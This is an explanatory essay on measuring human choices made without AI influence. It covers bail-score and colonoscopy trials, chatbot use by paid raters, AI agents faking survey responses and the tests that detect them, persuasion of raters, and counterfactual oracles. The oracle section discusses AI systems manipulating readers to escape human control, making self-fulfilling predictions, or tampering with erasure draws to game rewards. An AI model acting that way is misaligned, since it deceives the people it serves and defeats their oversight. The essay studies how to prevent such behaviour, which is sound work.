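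A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may also decide differently when one is missing. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the single judge in the data from Imai and colleagues saw cases both with and without printouts. To be consistent, such a judge might ignore the scores, or might infer their pattern and apply it to cases without a printout, which would contaminate the withheld cases. Suppose a judge who had never seen the scores would agree with the recommendations 65% of the time, and experience with the printouts raised that to 70% in withheld cases. The trial would then measure an effect of about 5.5 points when the full effect was about 10.5.

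Raji and Liu mainly model the first possibility. In one version, a judge follows the scores only after seeing them in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the judge scores in half of cases will find no effect, but a judge who sees them in every case will follow every recommendation. Raji and Liu explored such effects in simulations based on the Dane County data and did not observe changes in actual judges' behavior.

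*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties that randomized by defendant. If the judge didn't receive a person's score at one arrest, it would be withheld at every later arrest too. This prevents a judge from remembering that person's score, but not from learning how the scores work. To prevent that, a court system could randomly choose some judges to never see scores, though it would need many judges for a precise result.

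Dane County stopped withholding PSA scores in January 2020, when it began printing them for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Working without AI for a period

In the third protocol, doctors or other users turn the AI off for a while. The best-known evidence on how people then perform comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after, and covered 19 experienced endoscopists. It left out the first 100 examinations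 at each center to give doctors time to get used to the software.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

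The endoscopists may have come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. But the patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients included more men, which should have raised detection, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they could not adjust properly for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

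The last row of the table adds to the doubt, because detection with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced. In an analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Comparable centers that never introduced the software would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had none. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible causes, and calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

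*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill after AI was removed. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterward. For inexperienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between before and afterward was not statistically significant.

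Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the software because it didn't help them. If the loss is temporary, decisions made after a long break from AI would be less influenced by it than decisions made by alternating days with and without AI, but neither study compared breaks of different lengths.

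### Why a long-time user's decision is different

In a typical trial of AI assistance, the doctors in the unassisted group also use AI on other patients. Budzyń and colleagues conclude from their results that, if this has changed how the doctors work, the trial compares AI assistance with the unassisted work of AI users, not with ordinary practice before AI. In the Polish data, AI looks helpful compared with AI users' unassisted work (25.3% against 22.4%) and possibly harmful compared with practice before AI (25.3% against 28.4%). Their conclusion also applies well beyond medicine.

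Exposure to AI can also improve unassisted work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) evaluated six endoscopists and reported better later performance among those who had trained with AI. So a service can't correct for past exposure by subtracting a fixed amount, because it can't assume which direction exposure pushes unassisted decisions.

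The difference is harder to see in what people want. A second examination can show that an endoscopist missed an adenoma. But if Ana turns off her recommendations and picks another comedy, she hasn't made a mistake, and examining that evening's choice won't show how much of it comes from preference shift.

To learn that, the service needs unassisted decisions from before the exposure or from people who never had it. Ana could have answered questions about a range of films on the day she signed up. Her tastes would have changed somewhat anyway, so those answers would gradually go out of date. The service would also need similar people in a permanent holdout to measure that change.

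### How many unassisted decisions are enough

Researchers can learn a lot about one simple kind of preference from a few decisions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. The same people then made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use them to check the AI, which kept them from choosing whatever would fit their instructions.

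With no information about the person, the AI model predicted 65% of the new choices correctly. The written instructions raised this to 71%, and the 13 earlier choices raised it to 74%. Two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from ones designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from easy questions, on which most people agree, raised accuracy to only 68%. Similarly, a film service would learn more by asking Ana to choose between a comedy and a documentary that might both appeal to her than by offering her a good film and a dreadful one.

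Two choices are unlikely to be enough for films. A person's attitude to risk is fairly consistent across lotteries, but Chen and colleagues found that members' earlier guesses about other films, even similar ones, could not replace a guess about the film in question. The service may therefore need a separate unassisted answer for each film that matters.

Measuring the influence of advice across a population takes many more decisions. A trial needs roughly 1,000 cases with the advice and 1,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting an increase in agreement like Dane County's, from 70% to 75.5%.

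### Time, errors and forgone help

Asking people takes up their time, and most requests go unanswered. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of about 3.0 million prompts, and Chen and colleagues could compare only 551 guesses with a later rating, or one for roughly every 5,400 prompts shown. People who answer may also have different tastes from those who don't. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a public version of the data that logs unanswered prompts as well as answers, so researchers can study who responds.

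Withholding advice can also cause errors that the advice would have prevented. The Dane County trial apparently detected no such errors. In colonoscopy, the harm is uncertain. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it, a difference of one patient in eight. But another randomized trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection.

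Suppose a clinic examines 2,000 patients a year, turns the AI off for a random tenth of them, and finds adenomas in about a quarter of those 200. The clinic's estimate of unassisted detection will have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, as large as the decline in the Polish study. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points, about 16 of the 200 patients will go home with adenomas that the doctor would have found with its help. Halving the margin of error would take 800 unassisted examinations, and about 65 patients would then go home with such adenomas.

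Where a second look is practical, as with a stored scan, having the doctor answer first avoids most of this loss because the doctor still sees the advice before making the final decision, though deciding twice takes more time.

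## Keeping language models out of human ratings and surveys

A clinic can switch off its detection software to make sure a doctor works without it, but a company that pays people to rate things online can't switch off the chatbots its raters might open in another tab. This problem matters a great deal to companies that make chatbots, because they use human ratings to train *language models*, the systems that chatbots run on.

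In the usual procedure, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a second system, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score, s, so that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This has the same form as the choice model that Carroll and colleagues used to infer preferences from choices. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, so anything that sways the raters also affects those answers.

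Suppose the film service builds a chatbot that describes films, and 60% of subscribers prefer its short descriptions to its long ones. The reward model should then score short descriptions 0.41 higher. But a third of the paid raters secretly hand the comparison to another chatbot, which picks the long description 90% of the time. Short descriptions now win only 43% of comparisons, the reward model scores long ones 0.27 higher, and the service trains its chatbot to write long descriptions even though most subscribers prefer short ones. With these numbers, the reward model favors long descriptions once more than 20% of raters use the other chatbot.

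A model can also influence honest raters through the answers they are rating. An answer may have persuaded the rater, or pleased them by calling their question clever. This resembles the anchoring effect of seeing a star rating, except that an answer can also give reasons.

### Crowd workers with chatbots

The first good measurements of cheating date from summer 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words for a dollar each. They chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. To detect chatbot use, they trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed.

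The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33%) as synthetic with at least 98% probability. Keystroke records gave some support for these ratings, because the classifier labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample is tiny, though, and the 95% interval for the 33% estimate runs from 20% to 45%.

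A follow-up study on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, tested ways to prevent the cheating. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) first estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a chatbot for the same task. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.0% when people were directly asked not to use chatbots, 24.1% when copy and paste was disabled, and 15.8% with both measures. A vaguer request to write "in your own words" made no detectable difference. Asking people afterward was also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers caught through near-certain signs, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted using it.

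These numbers are out of date. Chatbots can now read text from a screen, so blocking copy and paste is a weaker obstacle than it was. People may also use chatbots less for rating than for summarizing, because a chatbot saves minutes on a summary but only seconds on a choice between two short film descriptions. They have more reason to use one when the answers to be rated are long and technical, and this is harder to detect because a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

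### AI agents that take whole surveys

An *agent*, an AI system that can operate software by itself, can fill in an entire survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one and gave it a different invented identity for each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents and might pay $1.50.

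Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents per poll would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. A lead of one percentage point in a poll of 1,600 people is only 16 people. Similarly, if a developer compares two nearly tied chatbots using 1,600 ratings, a small number of fake ratings could change which one leads.

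The agent's errors were systematic, which is worse for preference data than random errors. In one experiment, the researchers hypothesized that people are more willing to support a military strike on a country that isn't a democracy. The agent usually guessed this hypothesis. Its support was 57% for striking a non-democracy and 23% for striking a democracy, compared with 50% and 41% among people in an earlier study. An agent that rates chatbots might likewise favor the answer it infers the developer wants to win.

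Survey researchers objected to the word "existential". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate fails to distinguish between a person who gets help with an answer, an agent that completes one survey from a link, and an agent that survives for months on a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's device and history. Westwood demonstrated only the second. (One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their letter.) The distinction is sound and suggests that surveys without a managed panel are the most exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey, begun in September 2025, that jumped from 32 responses to 2,334. The researchers suspected that most of these were AI-generated.

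In its reply, *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), the panel company Verasight says its members must have a US mobile number from a paid carrier, match public records such as the voter file, and answer from the place where they registered. The company also limits how many surveys each person can take, which leaves little profit in running an AI agent.

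*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) has the best current estimates because the researchers also tested 211 people in person, so they know how often real people fail the tests. Five of the 12 tests worked well. The best one checked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or set tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people.

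| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents, simple instructions | 100% | 100% |

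Agents that worked alone from an improved version of Westwood's instructions also failed every time. Detection is still possible, though attention checks may be obsolete. The tests never caught one agent, whose designer knew them in advance, though the designer made no attempt to get past one of the five, Google's reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so it would lose money but could still be used to distort a result. At that price, 52 fake responses would cost about $324, and getting 52 accounts onto the panel and into the sample would take considerable work.

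A study funded by Prolific gives much lower figures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. The samples also differ, since the Prolific study used people with high approval ratings. Some of the failures Zhang and colleagues recorded may have come from people who looked up or pasted an answer. MTurk did far worse than the rest in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

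Neither study measures how many people ask a chatbot for advice and then type the answer themselves, which may be the most common kind of contamination. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

### When the answer persuades the rater

Experiments on political persuasion suggest how far a model can shift its readers' opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about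 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writing that models can out-argue people but "can't make you listen". Paid raters, however, have to read the whole answer as part of their job, and they judge it moments later.

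Contamination of ratings is therefore likely to be large when an answer makes a case for something and the rating depends on whether the rater agrees, and small when someone rates a film a month after chatting with a model about other things. I would treat 21 points as near the top of the range, since the chatbot was arguing to persuade and could respond to objections, while most answers that raters see do neither.

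Having raters compare two answers doesn't necessarily cancel the models' influence on their opinions. Suppose 45% of raters favor charging drivers to enter the city center. One model argues for the charge and another argues against it, and each rater reads both answers and then picks the one that matches their opinion at that point. If the first model is more persuasive and support rises to 55%, it wins by 55 to 45, and the developer rewards it for changing people's minds. Models do differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models tested and xAI's Grok was the least.

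The developer could ask for each rater's opinion of the charge before showing either answer, as in the answer-first protocols. Warning raters may also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced persuasion on every issue by at least 2 points. A simpler label had little effect. But an ordinary answer may persuade raters even when the model has no instructions to persuade, which leaves the developer with nothing to disclose.

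### What the safeguards cost, and whom they exclude

The entries below are rough judgments for a developer or survey firm that wants ratings made without AI.

| Safeguard | Cost | False accusations | People it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and timing records | Low | Few, if tested on real people first | Those who dictate or paste from a translator |
| Identity checks | Moderate | Few, mainly from mismatched records | Those with few public records or strong privacy concerns |
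| Supervised video sessions | High | Very few | Those without a camera or a private room |
| In-person panels | Highest | Very few | Those who live far away or can't travel |
| Data from before chatbots | Almost none | None | Anyone too young to have taken part |

When cheating is rare, a large share of the people who fail even a good test may be innocent. On Prolific, 12 of 200 people failed at least one of the five tests. If honest people fail as often online as they did in person, four or five of those 12 were innocent. On MTurk, where 41 people failed, only one or two would be innocent under the same assumption. A developer whose raters rarely cheat might do better with the typing test alone, which flagged none of the 211 people tested in person. That test requires typed text, so raters would have to write a sentence or two explaining each choice.

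Cruder signs of AI use are much less fair. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of people in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, which someone might do just to translate it. They warn that honest people who are repeatedly flagged may lose trust and stop making an effort. Westwood notes that harder puzzles also screen out people with less education and people working in a second language. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that some apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English who were answering for the money. Their answers may be worthless to the survey for reasons unrelated to AI.

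Identity checks establish only who started a survey, so supervision is used to establish who finished it. Rilla and colleagues consider live sessions the strongest form of verification, though these take far more staff time and recording them raises privacy concerns. As in the colonoscopy trials, supervision can't remove the effects of earlier exposure to AI, such as habits of wording and thought picked up from chatbots.

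Old data avoid that problem. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* defends two of its studies partly by noting that they ran in early 2022, when few people used language models. Old data can still show how people understand a sentence. They are less useful for studying preferences, which go out of date, and they can't include ratings of a chatbot that didn't exist yet.

A sensible compromise is to collect most ratings online and a few hundred in person, then use the in-person ratings to check the online ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. Dropping the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, which removed about three-quarters of the gap.

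### The case for letting raters use AI

Suppose a rater with no medical training compares two answers about whether two medicines are safe to take together. One, written by an AI, is fluent, confident and wrong. The rater may well choose it, and banning chatbots makes this more likely because the rater still reads the wrong answer but can't consult another AI that might have caught the error.

Some evidence suggests that AI help improves this sort of work. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, against 31% for the others. Asking people not to use chatbots also lowered the share of keywords kept in summaries that appeared to be human-written. The Danish colonoscopy trial also suggests a benefit from AI help. But such help doesn't always improve judgment. *AI-assisted teams outperform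 AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted teams were no better than unaided ones at assessing whether social-science research could be reproduced.

The chatbot summaries were also much more alike than the others, with a similarity score of 46% compared with 27%. It does no harm for everyone to reach the same correct answer on a factual question, such as whether two medicines interact. But a service that asks people which film description they like is paying to learn how raters differ.

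Help with facts can be separated from influence on preferences when the rating itself divides in two. Write a rater's opinion of an answer as

value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is a fact about the answer, such as whether it names the right director or gives away the ending, and each w is how much the rater cares. An AI can check the facts. It has no business changing the weights, and Ana is the only authority on how much she minds spoilers. The service could ask her for the weights first, then show her a report that checks every factual claim in both descriptions and adds nothing else.

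It could also test whether the report keeps to the facts, by showing it for a random half of comparisons and including pairs in which both descriptions are accurate. The report should move raters toward the accurate description when the other contains an error, but it should change hardly any choices when both are accurate. If raters pick the longer of two accurate descriptions 40% of the time without the report and 47% with it, most of those 7 points are probably contamination, although a few raters may have wrongly suspected an error that the report ruled out.

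The rule against adding anything matters because true statements can persuade too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) attributes the models' advantage mainly to supplying more information faster. An assistant that gave Ana six accurate points in favor of one description and one in favor of the other would be steering her without making any false claims.

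Some ratings combine a prediction with a value judgment. Developers often ask raters which of two answers is less harmful, and the rating depends both on what the rater expects to happen if someone follows the advice and on how much risk the rater thinks is acceptable. As with the judge in Dane County, a change in the rating doesn't show which of the two the AI has changed. Asking raters two questions, how likely the harm is and how likely it would have to be to make the answer unacceptable, would at least record the two judgments separately.

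## Rewarding an AI only when its output was withheld

A chatbot that argues well for a driving charge can win a rater's vote by changing the rater's mind. The safeguards described so far try to keep such influence out of the records. A developer could also remove the reward for influencing raters by giving the system no credit for any answer that a person has read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. They worried that a very capable oracle could manipulate its readers into releasing it from human control. A weaker system can have a milder version of this problem. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust the prediction, the company may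 go bankrupt, and the prediction is then scored as fully accurate.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design a *counterfactual oracle*. It works like this:

1. Someone asks about a quantity, F, that will be measurable later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The system gives its answer, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure*, and it has a small probability.
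4. Without an erasure, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R′ = I · R

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and R is a score for accuracy. R has to be a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the system gets the best expected score by giving its honest expectation of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the squared error.

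To see why influencing readers earns nothing, suppose the question is whether Ana will pick a comedy tonight. F is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, and her chance of picking one is p. The expected penalty is

E[(F − o)²] = (o − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (o − p)² is the error in the answer, and p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable Ana is. If she reads the answer, it may change p, so a system can lower its penalty by making her more predictable. If nobody reads it, p stays the same, and the system minimizes its penalty by answering p.

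Suppose Ana would pick a comedy half the time if left alone, but 90% of the time if the service told her there was a 90% chance she would.

| Answer | Expected penalty if Ana reads it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

A system rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read does better by saying 90%, while the counterfactual oracle does better by saying 50%. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle's expected penalties are a hundredth of those in the last column, but 50% is still the better answer.

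The same reasoning applies to an answer that would persuade people to release the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one such answer exists. It earns the system nothing, because the system has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads it.

The argument holds only if the system can't control the draw or the automatic scoring. For example, with a penalty like the one above, a system that could prevent erasures would always get a reward of zero, which is better than any penalty.

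Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody saw the prediction, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not when people saw the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people saw the network's prediction of 6.

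This experiment shows that the training works in a very simple world, but it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system that could manipulate people.

### Applying the design to preferences

The paper is about predicting events. The rest of this example applies its design to preferences, with a person's unassisted choice as the target.

Each evening the film service's system predicts which film a subscriber will choose, and the service normally recommends that film. On a random 1% of occasions, the service hides the recommendation, shows a plain list, and records the choice. Only these cases count toward the system's reward. They resemble Spotify's holdbacks, except that Spotify also trained its main prediction on recommendations that people had seen.

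The prediction target should be a choice rather than a rating. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, the service can't score a predicted rating unless the subscriber watches the film. In the MovieLens experiment, participants watched only about 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about. At that rate, 1,000 erasures would produce about a dozen ratings, all from people who had sought out the film themselves.

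If 100,000 people each ask the system one question and the erasure rate is 1%, the service gets 1,000 training cases, and 1,000 people go without an answer. The other 99,000 people get answers, but the system doesn't train on their cases. The table gives these numbers for other erasure rates, along with the margin of error for estimating the share of people who choose a comedy when that share is near half.

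| Erasure rate | Training cases | People without an answer | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 |

Ten times as many erasures cost ten times as much but make the estimate only about three times as precise.

The square-root formula for the best holdout size fits this oracle well because it learns only from the withheld cases. Suppose a perfect answer saves its reader one minute, and training on n cases leaves an average loss of 10/n minutes per answer. The best number of erasures is then √(10 × 100,000 / 1) = 1,000, or 1% of the 100,000 answers.

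The service can also ask several questions at once and add up the scores, as long as a single draw hides all the answers or none. If 5,000 people each ask 20 questions, a 1% rate leaves only 50 people without answers and produces 1,000 training cases. As with repeat visits in logged data, these cases contain less information than 1,000 choices by different people.

### Modeling the unread answer

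Everitt and colleagues represent the oracle with a *twin network*, a diagram of two copies of the world with the same background conditions. In the actual copy, people read the answer and it affects what they do. In the counterfactual copy, nobody reads it, and the system's reward depends on the outcome there. The answer can't raise the reward by changing the actual world, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

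In the notation used earlier, Ana sees the recommendation and responds with Y(1), but the system's reward depends on Y(0). The diagram shows the incentive but does not give the value of Y(0). To train a system this way without real erasures, the service would need a causal model of what Ana would have done without the recommendation. If that model wrongly put her chance of choosing a comedy at 70% instead of 50%, the oracle would score best by answering 70%.

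*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that simulates the erasure when it plans, so nobody has to go without an answer. The system learns about the world from ordinary records, then builds an imaginary version in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would score best in that imaginary world and displays it in the real one.

Holtman acknowledges that blank screens never occur in the ordinary records, so the learning system has to predict how people would respond to something it has never observed. Holtman suggests using occasions when people got an answer that addressed a different question and revealed nothing about the current one.

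That could work for unrelated events, but it is harder for films, because watching one often means not watching another that evening. If the service recommended a comedy last Tuesday, Ana's decision not to watch a documentary that night doesn't show what she would have done with no recommendation. A small number of real erasures would make Holtman's version much more trustworthy, since the service could check the model's predictions against them.

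### Earlier answers and sudden silence

Like a holdback, an erasure does not remove earlier preference shifts from the data. If the service hides 1% of its recommendations, Ana still reads about 99 for every one it hides.

The design can also leave the system a reason to cause that shift. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the task to be *episodic*, meaning the system maximizes its reward for the current question and ignores rewards for later ones. If the system instead maximized its total reward over a year, it could use the answers Ana reads to make her easier to predict on the nights she reads nothing.

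A company could recreate this incentive by accident. Suppose the film service tries two versions of the oracle on different subscribers for a year and keeps the one with the smaller penalty on erased answers. With one version, subscribers still choose comedies half the time when left alone, so the lowest possible penalty is 0.25. The other version has led its subscribers to choose comedies 95% of the time when left alone, so its penalty can be as low as 0.0475. The service keeps the version that changed people more, even though neither version was rewarded for an answer that someone read.

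Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn about this kind of selection and would use only a fixed set of data to choose between versions. The film service could compare both versions on the same choices made by new subscribers who had used neither.

People who rely on a system may also behave unusually when its output is withheld. They might wait for it to come back, choose in a hurry or consult another AI. Suppose half of subscribers would choose a comedy unaided, but 30% of those who see no recommendation open a rival app, whose recommendations lead 80% of them to choose a comedy. Then 59% of subscribers in the erased cases will choose comedies, and the oracle will learn to predict a mixture of its subscribers' tastes and the rival's recommendations.

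Armstrong and O'Rourke identified a version of this problem and said that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. People would read the second oracle's answer, so the first oracle's best answer might depend on what the second one will say. A film service can't enforce this rule as a laboratory can, but it can at least make the missing output less noticeable by showing a plain list in its place. A chatbot that refuses to answer a direct question can't cover the gap this way.

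### Whether the unread answer describes the right world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a more basic objection. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer went unread, but the person who asked does read it. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the oracle describes the wrong world. For example, an investor who reads that a company will make 6 can reasonably complain when it makes 7.8.

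The obvious remedy is to ask for an answer that will still be true after people read it. For the fictional company that answer is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But there may be several such answers. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, where any of 10%, 80% or 90% would become true if announced. Any system that picks one makes a decision about her future, and Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that freedom to pursue goals of its own.

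Heitzig therefore proposes a rule, fixed in advance, under which the oracle reports the smallest set of values that remains correct however the reader narrows it down. For a simple question, under mild assumptions, this set is the range from the value that would occur with no answer to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by repeatedly updating the answer. For the fictional company, updating gives 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on toward 10.5, so the oracle would report "6 to 10.5".

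One end of that range is roughly what the counterfactual oracle tries to learn, so erasures could help estimate it. The rest is harder to estimate because the system has to predict how people would react to every range it might announce, but it can test only the one it does announce. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

The rule's designers must also decide whether the set has to include every self-fulfilling value. In a worked version of the startup example, the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. Requiring every self-fulfilling value produces 10% to 90%, which treats the possibilities evenly but gives the founder very little information.

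Researchers working on Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without having goals, have taken several positions on rewarding an AI only when its output was withheld. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) favors questions that assume the output will be deleted or have no influence, but it warns about scenarios that are inconsistent with the training data. Deleting some answers before anyone reads them would help, because the training data would then include such cases.

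In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a different counterfactual, asking how likely an event would be if the system output some value q, and repeating the question for different values of q. This avoids Heitzig's objection, because people can read q in the imagined world. The system doesn't choose q while making the prediction, so it can't use that choice to influence the outcome. The researchers say getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

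Bengio and colleagues also model what would happen after people read a given prediction. If several predictions would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig suggests the smallest-set rule for this step.

### What Ana will do and what she wanted

Heitzig's objection is much weaker when the aim is to learn what a person wanted before seeing the system's output. In the example above, Ana would choose a comedy half the time on her own but 90% of the time after reading a 90% prediction. The film service needs the 90% figure to decide how much server capacity to reserve for comedies, but it needs the 50% figure to learn her taste without tonight's influence, because the 90% prediction is accurate only if she reads it.

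The objection is somewhat stronger when Ana asks because she doesn't know what she wants. Suppose she has never seen a Georgian film and asks which of two to start with. If the service hides its answer, she may pick the one with the nicer poster. The system's advice didn't influence that choice, but the choice is weak evidence of which film she would rather have seen.
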